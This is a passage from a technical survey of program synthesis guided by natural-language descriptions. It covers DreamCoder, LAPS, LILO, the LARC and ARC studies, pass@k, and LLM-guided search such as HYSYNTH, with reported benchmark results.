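where T is the number of tokens. No share is larger than 1, so the probability can't fall. If the right answer starts at 30% and the constraint removes 20% of the probability at one step and 10% at another, it rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9), or about 42%. If the constraint blocks the answer, its probability is zero. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, derive this result for a fixed prompt and a fixed chain of reasoning. In their experiments on mathematics and letter puzzles, constraints that ruled out invalid answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4%.

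Biagiola and colleagues' last experiment suggests the same is true of code. They switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and used a checker that accepted all valid TOML. Constrained decoding now beat unconstrained decoding, by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they removed features from the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97%.

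The modern system closest to SQLizer is the one in *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The language model writes the overall program, including the choices that depend on what the user wants. Wherever the program must refer to something that already exists, such as a database column, the system permits only names available at that point. When the program declares a new name, the system adds it to the permitted names.

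Without this restriction, models often produce names that don't exist. In one test where the model could write anything in place of a column name, all 90 database queries contained a nonexistent column. Better models may still make this mistake by using a plausible name from a similar language. One recent large model, asked for code in TileLang, a language for programming graphics chips, used a related language's name for a data type in every attempt. In the SQL tests, the restriction raised the share of queries that returned the right result from 76% to 100%. It slowed generation by 10.6% to 17.8% compared with ordinary grammar constraints.

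The restriction guarantees that a name exists, but the model still has to choose the right one. A query for a paper titled "VLDB 2010" would pass because it uses a real column. SQLizer would have given that query a low score because no row in the database matches.

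## Can descriptions teach a synthesizer better building blocks?

Most of the synthesizers described so far could only use primitives that someone had chosen for them. In library learning, the synthesizer builds some of its own. It solves some tasks, looks for code that recurs in the solutions, and adds that code to its primitives as new functions. Descriptions can help because people already have words, such as "vowel" and "hexagon", for many useful functions.

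### DreamCoder's cycle

DreamCoder, the 2020 system by Ellis and colleagues, learns a library from examples alone. It starts with a set of training tasks from one domain and repeats three phases:

1. **Wake.** It tries to solve a batch of tasks by enumeration, starting with the most probable programs, and keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. **Abstraction.** It looks for code that the solutions share and turns the most useful pieces into functions.
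3. **Dreaming.** It retrains the neural network that guides the search. The training material consists of solved tasks and "fantasies", which are random programs written with the new library and paired with the outputs they produce.

Learned functions can use ones learned earlier. On a set of 109 list-processing tasks, DreamCoder learned a function that finds the maximum of a list and used it in another that finds the n-th largest number. After six rounds, it took under ten minutes to find a program that sorts a list with five function calls. The same program written in the original primitives has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

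New functions can also make the search larger. Suppose a DSL has 20 primitives and a task needs a program of eight, so there are 20⁸, or about 26 billion, candidates of that length. Adding a function that replaces four of the eight shortens the program to five, and there are only 21⁵, or about 4 million, candidates of that length. But if the function doesn't help with a task, the number of candidates rises from 20⁸ to 21⁸, an increase of about 48%. Adding ten such functions would multiply the number by about 26.

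### Why compression can choose a poor function

DreamCoder chooses functions by compression. It looks for the library that minimises

size of the library + total size of the solutions when rewritten with that library

It also considers equivalent ways of writing each solution, because two programs can share a structure that their original code hides.

Wong and colleagues use a drawing task to show how this can go wrong. This program draws a large hexagon by repeatedly moving the pen three units and turning it by a sixth of a circle:

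`for ∞ (move_pen (* unit_line 3) (/ 2π 6))`

From solutions like this one, DreamCoder could extract either of two functions (the names are added here for clarity):

```
polygon3(n)   = for ∞ (move_pen (* unit_line 3) (/ 2π n))
polygon(n, s) = for ∞ (move_pen (* unit_line s) (/ 2π n))
```

The first draws any regular polygon with sides three units long. A programmer would probably prefer the second, which can also vary the side length, but compression may favour the first.

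A simplified count shows why. Each definition has nine symbols on its right-hand side. Using `polygon3` takes two symbols, its name and the number of sides, while using `polygon` takes three. If DreamCoder has solved ten tasks with polygons of side 3, the totals are 9 + 20 = 29 symbols for `polygon3` and 9 + 30 = 39 for `polygon`. Adding one small polygon, which `polygon3` can't draw and which therefore needs nine symbols, brings the totals to 38 and 42. The general function has the smaller total only after a second small polygon is added, when the totals are 47 and 45.

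DreamCoder compresses only solutions to tasks it has already solved, and these may be a poor guide to later tasks. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) compared compression with the choices of 60 people, who built patterns from simple shapes and could save any intermediate result for later use. When each new pattern extended an earlier one, compressing past solutions was close to the best strategy. In a second experiment, where each group of four patterns shared a hidden component, the pieces people saved suited the whole sequence better than those chosen by compression or by the language model GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting.

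A description can supply some of the missing information. For example, the phrases "large six gon" and "small nine gon" share the word "gon", which suggests using a single function for both. Their size words differ, so the function should probably let size vary.

### LAPS: matching words to functions

LAPS (Language for Abstraction and Program Search) is the extension of DreamCoder that Wong and colleagues built around this idea. It learns a joint model of programs and descriptions, which multiplies DreamCoder's prior by P(description | program). To estimate the second factor, LAPS borrows a statistical method from 1993 for translating between human languages, and treats the program as the sentence to translate. In simplified form,

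P(description | program) ∝ the product of P(w | f) over all words w in the description and all functions f in the program

Here P(w | f) is the probability of the word *w* as a translation of the function *f*. LAPS estimates these probabilities from solved tasks. If the solutions for "six gon" and "nine gon" both use `polygon`, and few other solutions do, P("gon" | `polygon`) rises. This simple model can learn from fewer than ten solved tasks, but it largely ignores how words combine, which is a serious weakness for words like "not".

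LAPS uses the translation probabilities to improve both the search and the library:

- **Practice with descriptions.** During the dreaming phase, LAPS generates a description for each random program. The network can therefore practise on an unlimited supply of described tasks.
- **New words.** A word that occurs only in unsolved tasks has no known translation. LAPS assumes that it probably refers to a function that solutions have rarely used, and makes P(w | f) proportional to 1 ÷ P(f | library). If `move` has a probability of 0.3 and `pen_up` has 0.02, a new word points to `pen_up` 15 times as strongly. This is called mutual exclusivity, after children's tendency to assume that an unfamiliar word means something they have no word for yet.
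- **Functions that match words.** LAPS adds the size of the translation model to the total that compression minimises. If it has linked "gon" to `for`, `move_pen` and `/`, a function containing all three can replace three links with one. This favours functions that correspond to single words.

*From Abstraction to Action* (Lisha and Tsarfaty, 2026) points out that the last of these has a limit. The words only help to score functions that compression has already extracted from solutions, so they cannot introduce a function whose code the synthesizer has never written.

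### Did language improve the search or the library?

Wong and colleagues tested LAPS on three kinds of task, all with both examples and descriptions. The string tasks (1,000 for training and 500 for testing) involved rules such as replacing every vowel with another letter. The graphics tasks (200 and 111) were drawings such as "a small nine gon next to a small square". The scene tasks (212 and 115) were questions or instructions about a set of objects, such as "How many red rubber things are there?" Templates generated the descriptions in the main experiments. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each version solved.

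| Version | Strings | Graphics, mean of runs | Graphics, best run | Scenes, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, no language | 33.4 | 42.6 | 49.6 | 73.9 |
| Descriptions fed directly to the network | 46.0 | 23.2 | 26.1 | 49.5 |
| LAPS, language in search only | 52.2 | 52.9 | 92.8 | 88.1 |
| + assumption about new words | 57.0 | 80.2 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| + preference for functions that match words | 54.6 | 82.0 | 98.2 | 95.9 |

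On graphics tasks, the full version of LAPS raised DreamCoder's mean score from 42.6% to 82.0%. Feeding descriptions directly to the network lowered the score to 23.2%. That network trained only on the tasks it had solved, without the practice descriptions that LAPS generates.

The assumption about new words accounts for most of the improvement in the graphics mean. It raised the mean by 27 points, mainly by preventing bad runs, since the best run became slightly worse. The preference for functions that match words is the part of LAPS aimed most directly at the library. It added less than two points to the graphics mean and almost 14 on scenes, but lowered the score on strings by more than two.

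The strongest evidence that language helped LAPS do more than use each new task's description comes from tests without descriptions. Given only examples at test time, LAPS solved 52.4% of string tasks (DreamCoder solved 33.4%), 91.0% of graphics tasks (49.6%) and 95.6% of scene tasks (67.8%). The DreamCoder figures for graphics and scenes are from its best graphics run and from the scene test with tasks sorted by sentence length.

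This comparison doesn't isolate the library, because the network that guided the search had also trained with language. Wong and colleagues therefore removed the network and simply enumerated programs from each system's best library. The LAPS library still solved more tasks: 33.2% versus 27.2% for strings, 62.2% versus 41.4% for graphics, and 93.0% versus 53.6% for scenes. So language did produce better functions, though the benefit on strings was small. Some of this improvement may be indirect, since solving more training tasks also gives compression more solutions to work from.

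LAPS did worse when people wrote the training descriptions than when templates generated them. With human language in both training and testing, it solved 48.6% of string tasks and 58.6% of graphics tasks in its best run. Both results are better than DreamCoder's, but the graphics result is well below the 98.2% that LAPS achieved with templates. Most of that drop came from training, because a version trained on templates still solved 89.2% of graphics tasks when it received human descriptions only at test time.

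Vocabulary probably explains much of this. The string templates contained 44 different words, whereas people used 727 in the training descriptions alone. A model that translates word by word needs many examples of the same word paired with the same function, and a few hundred tasks don't provide enough. On scenes, LAPS solved 95.6% even with human training descriptions, but those descriptions were only paraphrases of the template sentences.

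### LILO: giving functions names

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) replaced the small translation model with large language models already trained on extensive text and code. The system first prompts Codex to write programs from descriptions, then searches by enumeration. Stitch, a compression tool, extracts functions from the solutions. This usually takes only seconds, so LILO can rebuild the library from scratch in every round and drop functions that no longer look useful.

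Stitch gives its functions names such as `fn_42`, which give a language model no information about what the functions do. LILO therefore shows each function and some examples of its use to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which writes a name and a short explanation. In the string domain, `fn_42` matched a, e, i, o or u, and the model renamed it `vowel_regex`. A search without prior knowledge of vowels would have had 26⁵, or about 12 million, combinations of five letters to consider. Later functions could build on the name, as in `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

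LILO can run with or without the names, so its experiments isolate their effect. The table gives the mean percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

| Version | Strings | Scenes | Graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, named and explained functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and enumeration, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
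| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Unnamed library functions made the language model perform worse in every domain. Adding names and explanations recovered less than half of the drop on strings, most of it on scenes and none of it on graphics. Even with both, the model did no better than it had without a library. The full system clearly beat the version with enumeration and no library only on graphics. Results there varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 22 points) that three runs are weak evidence.

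Wrong explanations may be one reason names did not help on graphics. Grand and colleagues found that GPT gave two polygon functions names that described their loops but not the shapes they drew. It also wrote that one of the functions doubled the side length, which in fact stayed constant.

LILO's libraries look better when the search doesn't use a language model. Enumeration alone solved 64.3% of string tasks and 41.1% of graphics tasks with LILO's libraries, compared with 41.6% and 30.6% with libraries from a language-guided version of DreamCoder. The two sets of libraries performed almost equally on scene tasks.

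### Libraries that language models write themselves

LILO still left the choice of functions to compression. Many later systems also let a language model write the reusable code or instructions, and the first thing to check is whether the system ever reuses them. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, examined LEGO-Prover, which translates mathematical proofs from English into a computer-checkable form and saves small proven results for later. Of 189 successful proofs with GPT-4o-mini, 13 contained a saved result word for word, but no saved result appeared word for word in more than one proof. Each attempt also cost about six times as much as one by a simpler system without a library. With equal computing budgets, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% of the problems and the simpler system solved 35.9%.

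Lisha and Tsarfaty tested whether descriptions could suggest functions when there were no solved programs to compress. Their tasks come from a game in which one player tells another how to colour a board of hexagonal tiles. People use words such as "flower" for a group of seven tiles, so the instructions contain many words that could become functions. Language models wrote a library of functions from the training instructions and the resulting boards. The researchers also wrote one by hand, with 41 functions.

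Each finished board received a score from 0 to 1 for how well its coloured tiles matched the correct ones. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.740 with only basic drawing operations, 0.757 with the best type of library it wrote itself, and 0.831 with the human library. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of the three ways of writing a library beat the basic operations on average.

The averages for GPT-5.1 don't show how much its runs differed. One of its libraries scored 0.816, close to the human library's score. Another, written with the same method, scored 0.700 because it treated the hexagonal board as a rectangular grid. Seven of its ten functions depended on this mistake, and all seven ran without errors while colouring the wrong tiles. Testing the library on the training boards might have exposed the problem, but the model never did this. In DreamCoder and LILO, every learned function comes from programs that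 have already solved a task.

Agents that save "skills", which are reusable instructions or code for later tasks, show a similar pattern. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills written by people raised the success rates of three agents by 18 to 25 percentage points. When the same agents wrote their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some of the self-written skills contained mistakes stated confidently, and the agents never opened others. Automatic methods have since improved. *Skill∞* (2026) reports that skills its system optimised from a generic starting point achieved a 60.7% success rate on this benchmark, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills and 45.5% for none.

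*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) compares skills written as text with skills written as code. Its web agents saved skills as programs and checked them by running them. When the agents could only read these programs in memory, they succeeded on 36.4% of tasks. Rewriting the same programs as text raised this to 39.0%, while unchecked text skills gave 32.6%, so checking the skills mattered at least as much as whether they were written as text or code. Agents that could run their saved programs directly did better than agents with text skills.

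*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared skills written as text with skills written as code, using 11 models on three sets of office, app and data-analysis tasks. Skills that summarised a whole task lowered average success by 1.2 points when written as text and 4.1 when written as code. Skills for individual subtasks raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code. Text was not better for every model, however. On the app tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 68.3% of the time without skills, 72.4% with text skills for subtasks and 77.5% with code skills for subtasks.

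## What do people put in instructions that a synthesizer cannot execute?

LAPS learned less from human descriptions than from template sentences, and varied vocabulary may not be the only reason. When people explain a task, they not only give the steps but also say what to look for, repeat a point in other words and mention how the result should look. Acquaviva and colleagues collected such explanations in a dataset called LARC (Language-complete Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) and tested what a synthesizer could do with them.

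### The puzzles and the game

LARC is based on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet published in 2019 as a test of general reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the input contains several shapes and the output contains only the biggest. The grids have up to 30 rows and columns and use ten colours. *H-ARC* (2024) cites an early estimate that people reach 83.8% accuracy on a sample of 40 puzzles. ARC has no DSL, so anyone who wants to solve it by program synthesis must first choose the primitives.

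Acquaviva and colleagues turned the puzzles into a game with two roles, which 323 online workers completed. A describer saw the example grids and filled in a form with three parts: what to expect in the input, how big the output grid should be, and how to make the output. The describer then had to solve the puzzle from their own description, which the researchers discarded if the attempt failed. A builder received the description and a new input grid, but none of the examples, and drew the output with tools for painting, copying and filling.

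For 354 of the 400 puzzles, or 88%, at least one builder drew the right grid from a description, but only about half of all attempts succeeded. The first figure is higher because a puzzle counts toward the 88% if even one attempt succeeds, however many others fail. If every attempt had an even chance, three attempts per puzzle would produce almost the same result, since all three would fail for only 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the puzzles.

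Some puzzles were much harder than others, and the researchers did not divide the attempts equally. An algorithm assigned participants to the puzzles where the quality of the best description was most uncertain, and it was more likely to have them write a new description when the existing ones kept failing. This kept the cost to $3,667, compared with at least $10,800 for collecting 20 annotations per puzzle.

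ARC shows a similar gap without any descriptions. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reports that the average person solved 60.2% of ARC's evaluation puzzles, while at least one person solved 97.8%.

A success rate of one half is low, given that every description came from someone who had just solved the puzzle. Most failures must therefore have come from the wording, the builder's interpretation of it, or drawing mistakes. A "successful" description in LARC is one that worked at least once, so the next reader might still get it wrong.

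### Steps, framing and checks

Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from the successful descriptions, 22% of the total, using 17 tags. A phrase could have several tags. Many phrases resembled ordinary programming, such as "keep going until", which is a loop. About half mentioned objects, and three-quarters of those gave the position of one thing relative to another. *MADIL* (2025), which presents another ARC synthesizer, cites LARC as evidence that people think about these puzzles in terms of objects and tend to state what should be true instead of listing operations.

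The table gives an example of six of the tags.

| Kind of phrase | What it does | Example from LARC |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Tells the builder to do something | "Fill each enclosed hole with yellow" |
| Framing | Points out what matters in the grid | "1 or 2 squares filled in with the same color on a black background" |
| Validation | Gives a way to check the result | "You should end up with all blue boxes touching each other" |
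| Clarification | Repeats a step in other words | "or 5 rows or whatever the number of rows is before it repeats" |
| Example | Gives a concrete case | "for example if it is light blue, change to dark red" |
| Metaphor | Appeals to common knowledge | "A pattern like a long A" |

Procedures, framing and validation occurred about equally often, but a computer could directly carry out only the procedures. The researchers think this is because ordinary language offers far more concepts than a DSL, so the describer first has to tell the builder which ones are relevant. Describers also seem to expect their steps to be ambiguous. For example, a builder who ends up with two blue boxes far apart knows they have misunderstood and can try another interpretation.

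The form probably accounts for some of the framing, because its first part was specifically for describing what the builder should see in the input.

The form had no section for checks, so the validation phrases are better evidence of what people do unprompted. Because the researchers tagged only successful descriptions, the analysis can't show whether framing or validation made a description more likely to work.

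A validation phrase states a condition on the output, so a synthesizer could use it to rule out wrong programs, as examples do. But the synthesizer would have to recognise the phrase as a test. If it takes "all blue boxes touching each other" as a step, it will look for a program that moves boxes together.

### A synthesizer works from the same descriptions

Acquaviva and colleagues then gave the descriptions to their synthesizer, which used the 103-primitive DSL from the earlier search example. Its neural network estimated which primitives the program would need and which would follow which. The synthesizer searched for 720 seconds per puzzle on 24 processors and kept the three most probable programs that fitted the examples. A puzzle counted as solved if any of the three gave the right answer for the new grid.

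Training the network was difficult because LARC pairs descriptions with grids, not with programs. The system had to find its own training programs, starting from ten that an unguided search had found. To create more training data, the researchers wrote a short English phrase for each primitive, generated random programs and joined the matching phrases into descriptions. One reads "place block on input grid remove color from block yellow".

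| What the synthesizer worked from | Training puzzles solved (of 200) | Test puzzles solved (of 183) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 15 | 18 |
| Examples and description | 13 | 16 |
| Examples and description, with artificial training pairs | 21 | 22 |
| Description only | – | 1 |
| Description only, with artificial training pairs | – | 0 |

Acquaviva and colleagues call the overall results "comically bad", and the improvement from 18 to 22 may be luck because each figure comes from a single run. They list seven puzzles that the synthesizer solved with language but not from examples alone. If all seven are test puzzles from the best run, the synthesizer must also have failed on three that it solved without language. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time, as with ten coin tosses.

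With only a description, the synthesizer had nothing to check its programs against, so it returned its three best guesses untested. Sometimes the description also left out information the program needed. For one of the seven puzzles, the listed description is "copy one of the figures and just that figure", but the correct program copies the symmetrical one. A search can find the symmetry requirement by testing programs on the examples, but not from this description.

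Acquaviva and colleagues gave three explanations for the poor results. Their DSL may not have been able to express every rule. Picking the relevant primitives out of 103 was hard. Their method also treated a description as a paraphrase of the program, with each phrase standing for a piece of code, so it misinterpreted phrases that served as framing or validation. Experiments with language models since 2023 make it possible to test each explanation.

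### Was the DSL too small?

Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, replaced the DSL with Python. They gave GPT-4 the examples and LARC's human descriptions for 100 puzzles chosen at random from the same 400. GPT-4 wrote eight programs per description and could revise them up to three times after seeing where they failed. The researchers also tried several versions without human descriptions or without programs.

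| What GPT-4 did | Puzzles solved (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Answered directly from the examples | 17 |
| Answered with a human description, without writing a program | 19 |
| Wrote 64 programs from the examples | 23 |
| Wrote programs from its own summarised descriptions, with revisions | 30 |
| Wrote eight programs from a human description, without revisions | 38 |
| The same, with up to three rounds of revisions | 45 |

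The value of human descriptions is much clearer here than in the LARC experiment. Without any revisions, GPT-4 solved 38 puzzles when it had descriptions and tried eight programs per puzzle, but only 23 without descriptions, even with 64 programs per puzzle. This is partly because the describers had already done the hardest part, finding the rule, and GPT-4 only had to translate it into a program.

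The move to Python can't take all the credit, though. Wang and colleagues also ran the winning program from a 2020 ARC competition, which used a hand-built DSL and no language at all, and it solved 43 of the 100 puzzles. So the low scores in the LARC study came partly from that particular DSL and search method. (The comparison is rough, since the LARC study allowed three answers per puzzle and Wang and colleagues allowed one.)

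Some rules are very awkward to write in Python, even though it can in principle express any rule a computer can follow. One puzzle that defeated GPT-4 involves finding an irregular shape and filling it in an irregular pattern, which Wang and colleagues say is difficult even for human programmers. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes switching from Python to English because the rules for a harder set of ARC puzzles led to "unwieldy, brittle code". Other copies of the language model apply each set of instructions to the training examples, and the system revises the instructions that score best.

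*ARCANA* (2026) instead turns rules into code because English rules are often ambiguous or self-contradictory, though it acknowledges that some of its puzzles have rules that are hard to code. The problem of scope has therefore become a trade-off between code, which does the same thing every time but makes some human concepts hard to express, and English, which expresses them easily but leaves the result dependent on how a model interprets the words.

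### Is it still hard to choose the right primitives?

This explanation mostly no longer applies to widely used programming languages. GPT-4 solved more than a third of the puzzles within eight attempts, without having to search through a list of 103 options. It often used functions from NumPy, a popular Python library for working with grids of numbers.

In an unfamiliar language, however, a model may use primitives that don't exist. Acquaviva and colleagues ran a small test with GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant that used Codex at the time. They showed it about 400 artificial descriptions paired with programs in their DSL, followed by a human description of each of the seven puzzles mentioned above. Only seven of its 70 programs were valid, and none was correct. Copilot often invented primitives, such as `copy_shape_to_output_grid`. A much newer model made the same kind of mistake when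 it made up the TileLang data type described in the section on partial programs.

Even in Python, a model has to work out what the words refer to in the grid. In a typical piece of framing, one describer wrote that the input had a "color pattern on the left side". GPT-4 used the phrase but took the pattern to be the first three columns, which was the wrong part of the grid, and wrote an incorrect program. When GPT-4 described the same puzzle, it mentioned a "3x3 colored square" on the left, and that description led to a correct program.

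### Do synthesizers still treat descriptions as paraphrases of code?

Treating a description as a paraphrase of the program works well when people write one sentence per step. Acquaviva and colleagues compare LARC with SCONE, an older dataset in which every program has five actions, each described in its own sentence. Each of SCONE's three domains has at most 33 primitives and more than 4,400 examples. LARC has 103 primitives and 354 puzzles, and its descriptions are free text that explains the whole rule at once.

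"Copy only the biggest shape into the output grid" is about as close to a plain command as LARC gets, but it still doesn't match the program word for word, because the DSL has no primitive for "biggest". The correct program finds the blocks of each colour, counts the cells in each block, sorts the blocks by that count and takes the first. The artificial training pairs, which join one phrase to each primitive, strengthened the paraphrase assumption and produced the best result in the study, so the assumption was a useful approximation even here.

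Language models can use a description without matching it to code phrase by phrase. In a later test, Acquaviva and colleagues asked GPT-4 to produce the output grid directly, without writing a program. It solved 109 of the 354 puzzles when given examples, a description or both. It needed the examples in one puzzle to interpret "drilling a hole", and the description in another for the rule that shapes are coloured red, yellow and blue in order of decreasing size.

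Newer models do far better with descriptions alone. *MARC2* (2026) tested eight models on 791 puzzles from ARC's harder successor, using descriptions with the same three parts as LARC's. The models solved 35.9% to 68.7% of the puzzles from the description alone and 9.6% to 37.8% from examples alone. Adding the examples to the description lowered every model's score by 0.7 to 15 percentage points, whereas examples had been essential in the LARC study.

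But these descriptions were easier to follow than LARC's. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them after solving the puzzles, and the dataset includes only those from which a fresh copy of Claude could find the answer. The results show that language models can carry out a clear description that isn't worded like code, but not how well they would cope with what an ordinary person writes.

In *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning*, Ye, Wang and Wang (2026) treated much of the content of the human descriptions as noise. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 shorten each description to a statement of the rule, cutting the average length from 154 tokens to 42, partly because their text encoder could accept only 77. They then trained a small vision model with the short versions and tested it on new puzzles without descriptions. Its accuracy rose from 49.75% to 50.62% with one answer per puzzle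 and fell from 55.63% to 55.37% with two. These differences are too small to be good evidence of whether the condensed descriptions helped.

A direct test would be to remove the framing or validation phrases from human descriptions and measure how much worse a language model does. Neither Wang and colleagues nor *MARC2* ran this test. The part of the paraphrase explanation about word-by-word matching no longer applies to these models, but it is still unclear how much they gain from the rest of what people write.

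*MARC2* offers some evidence about metaphor, which is even further from executable code. Each model solved between 57 and 126 puzzles when given both examples and a figurative clue, after failing them with either alone. Some of these successes were probably luck, because the project generated 15 alternative clues for each puzzle and only one had to work. In Baumgaertner's *NARC* (2026), a related project that pairs grids with short stories, about one in six such results changed when the researchers reran the test.

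## How do large language models use descriptions to search for programs?

Most of the synthesizers described so far used one component to interpret the description and another to try out programs. In a large language model, one set of learned probabilities can do both jobs. The model writes a program one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the description and on all the code written so far. The probability of the whole program is the product:

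P(program | description) = P(token 1 | description) × P(token 2 | description, token 1) × …

Like a language model, a probabilistic grammar multiplies the probabilities of its choices, but those probabilities depend on little or no context. A language model uses more context, which makes it much better at guessing programs. However, computing each probability requires running the model, so listing programs from most to least probable is usually too slow. Most systems draw random samples from the model instead, even though some will be duplicates.

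A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. At temperatures close to zero, the model writes almost the same program every time, so extra samples add little.

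### Measuring repeated attempts with pass@k

The usual measure for a model that can try several times is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Many different programs can behave correctly, so p is the total probability of all of them. Researchers don't know p, so they draw a larger batch of n samples and count the number c that are correct. The paper that introduced Codex estimates pass@k from these counts:

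pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct program. Suppose a model writes ten programs and two are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three programs, and 56 of them include only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The first formula gives 49% with p = 0.2. It underestimates pass@k on average because it allows the same program to be chosen more than once.

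A model's average pass@1 on a benchmark doesn't show how much extra samples will help. A model with a 40% chance of solving every task has a 99.4% chance of solving each one at least once in ten samples (its pass@10), while a model that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@10 of only 40%. Real models fall in between. *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The model solved 40.3% of them with one sample and 55.6% with 200, whereas 200 samples would have solved practically all of them if every problem had been equally hard.

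### Recognising the right sample

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the samples is correct, but a user needs to receive the correct one. The standard way to look for it is filtering by execution, in which the synthesizer runs every sample on the available examples or tests and discards those that fail.

In the year task, suppose the user wants the year of first publication, so "Reprinted 2004, first published 1962" should give 1962. Suppose also that 5% of the model's samples do this and the other 95% return the first four-digit number. Both kinds of program pass the two original examples. A batch of 100 samples has a 99.4% chance of containing a correct program, but a synthesizer that picks at random among the programs that pass will return a correct one only 5% of the time, however many samples it draws. Picking the most common behaviour is even worse, because that will nearly always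 be returning the first number.

If the user adds the reprint line as an example, the filter removes the wrong programs and the success rate rises to 99.4%. The filter can't help if the model hardly ever generates programs that fit this reading of the description. If only one sample in 100,000 did, a batch of 100 would contain a correct program about 0.1% of the time.

Some wrong programs pass every example used to filter them. In *Guiding Enumerative Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Li, Parsert and Polgreen (2024) found that GPT-3.5, given only examples, tended to write a long list of conditions that returned the right output for each listed input. Such a program is useless for any other input. ARC puzzles are less vulnerable to this, perhaps because a program has to get every cell of several grids right. In their 2023 experiments, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues found only one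 puzzle for which a program passed all the examples but failed on the new grid.

### Turning wrong guesses into search weights

Filtering discards nearly correct programs along with badly wrong ones. HYSYNTH, the 2024 system by Barke and colleagues, uses both kinds to guide a symbolic search.

One ARC puzzle requires the program to recolour each grey object to match a single-cell neighbour. GPT-4o wrote ten programs in an unfamiliar DSL, and all were wrong. Six were identical and left out the single-cell condition. But nearly all ten used the right operations for colours and neighbours, and none used irrelevant operations such as rotation.

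HYSYNTH normally draws 100 samples and counts how often they use each rule of the grammar. It then sets

P(rule) = (uses of this rule + 1) ÷ (uses of all rules that could fill the same gap + number of such rules)

HYSYNTH adds 1 to every operation's count in the samples, which keeps all programs reachable. If four operations can fill a gap, and one appears ten times in the samples while the others never appear, that operation gets a probability of 11/14, or 79%, and each of the others gets 1/14, or 7%. Samples that break the rules of the DSL still contribute, because HYSYNTH can count the operation names in them.

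These probabilities guide a bottom-up search, which builds small pieces of code and combines them into larger ones. When two pieces give the same outputs on all the examples, the search keeps only one, which saves a great deal of work. HYSYNTH scores pieces with a grammar that ignores context, rather than directly with the language model, because the search stores each piece it keeps, such as `color_of(self)`, once and reuses it in many programs. The grammar gives the piece one fixed probability, whereas the language model would give it a different probability in each program.

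Barke and colleagues tested HYSYNTH on 299 tasks: 160 ARC puzzles, 70 string tasks and 69 TensorFlow tasks. With ten minutes per task, it solved 58%. The same search without guidance solved 40%, and the 100 samples from GPT-4o alone solved 2%. GPT-4o solved none of the string tasks, but its guesses helped the search solve five times as many of them as it did unguided. HYSYNTH got most of this benefit with only ten samples, solving five fewer string tasks than with 100. The number of samples made almost no difference in the other two domains.

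Li, Parsert and Polgreen tried a similar method on 609 tasks with logical specifications. One task is to find the largest of three numbers, and its specification requires the result to equal one of the numbers and be no smaller than any of them. Their search proposes a program that works for a few inputs, and a solver then looks for any input on which the program violates the specification. If the solver finds one, the search adds it to the inputs that programs must handle and continues.

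| Method | Tasks solved (of 609) | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone, up to six attempts | 303 | 49.8 |
| Search alone | 309 | 50.7 |
| Search weighted by GPT-3.5's wrong programs | 322 | 52.9 |
| Search that consults GPT-3.5 as it runs | 408 | 67.0 |
| cvc5, a leading solver with no language model | 415 | 68.1 |
| GPT-3.5 first, then weighted search if it fails | 488 | 80.1 |

The best result comes mostly from combining GPT-3.5 with the weighted search, because the two are good at different kinds of tasks. They solved only 137 of the same tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 112 of the 138 tasks that asked for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats, while the unweighted search solved 22. On tasks that manipulate strings of bits, the unweighted search solved 253 of 384 and GPT-3.5 solved 137. The weights contributed little, since the search solved only 13 more tasks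 with them than without them.

Consulting the model during the search provides better evidence that guidance helps, because it raised the total number of tasks solved from 309 to 408. At regular intervals, the search sent GPT-3.5 the unfinished program and, if the model's earlier help had failed, the latest wrong candidate with an input on which it failed. GPT-3.5 suggested helper functions, which the search added to its grammar. The search found only solutions with fewer than three operators without this help, but some solutions had more than 20 with it. The guidance probably also hurt on some tasks. The tasks that only cvc5 could solve tended to have short solutions with uncommon operators, which a language model rarely suggests.

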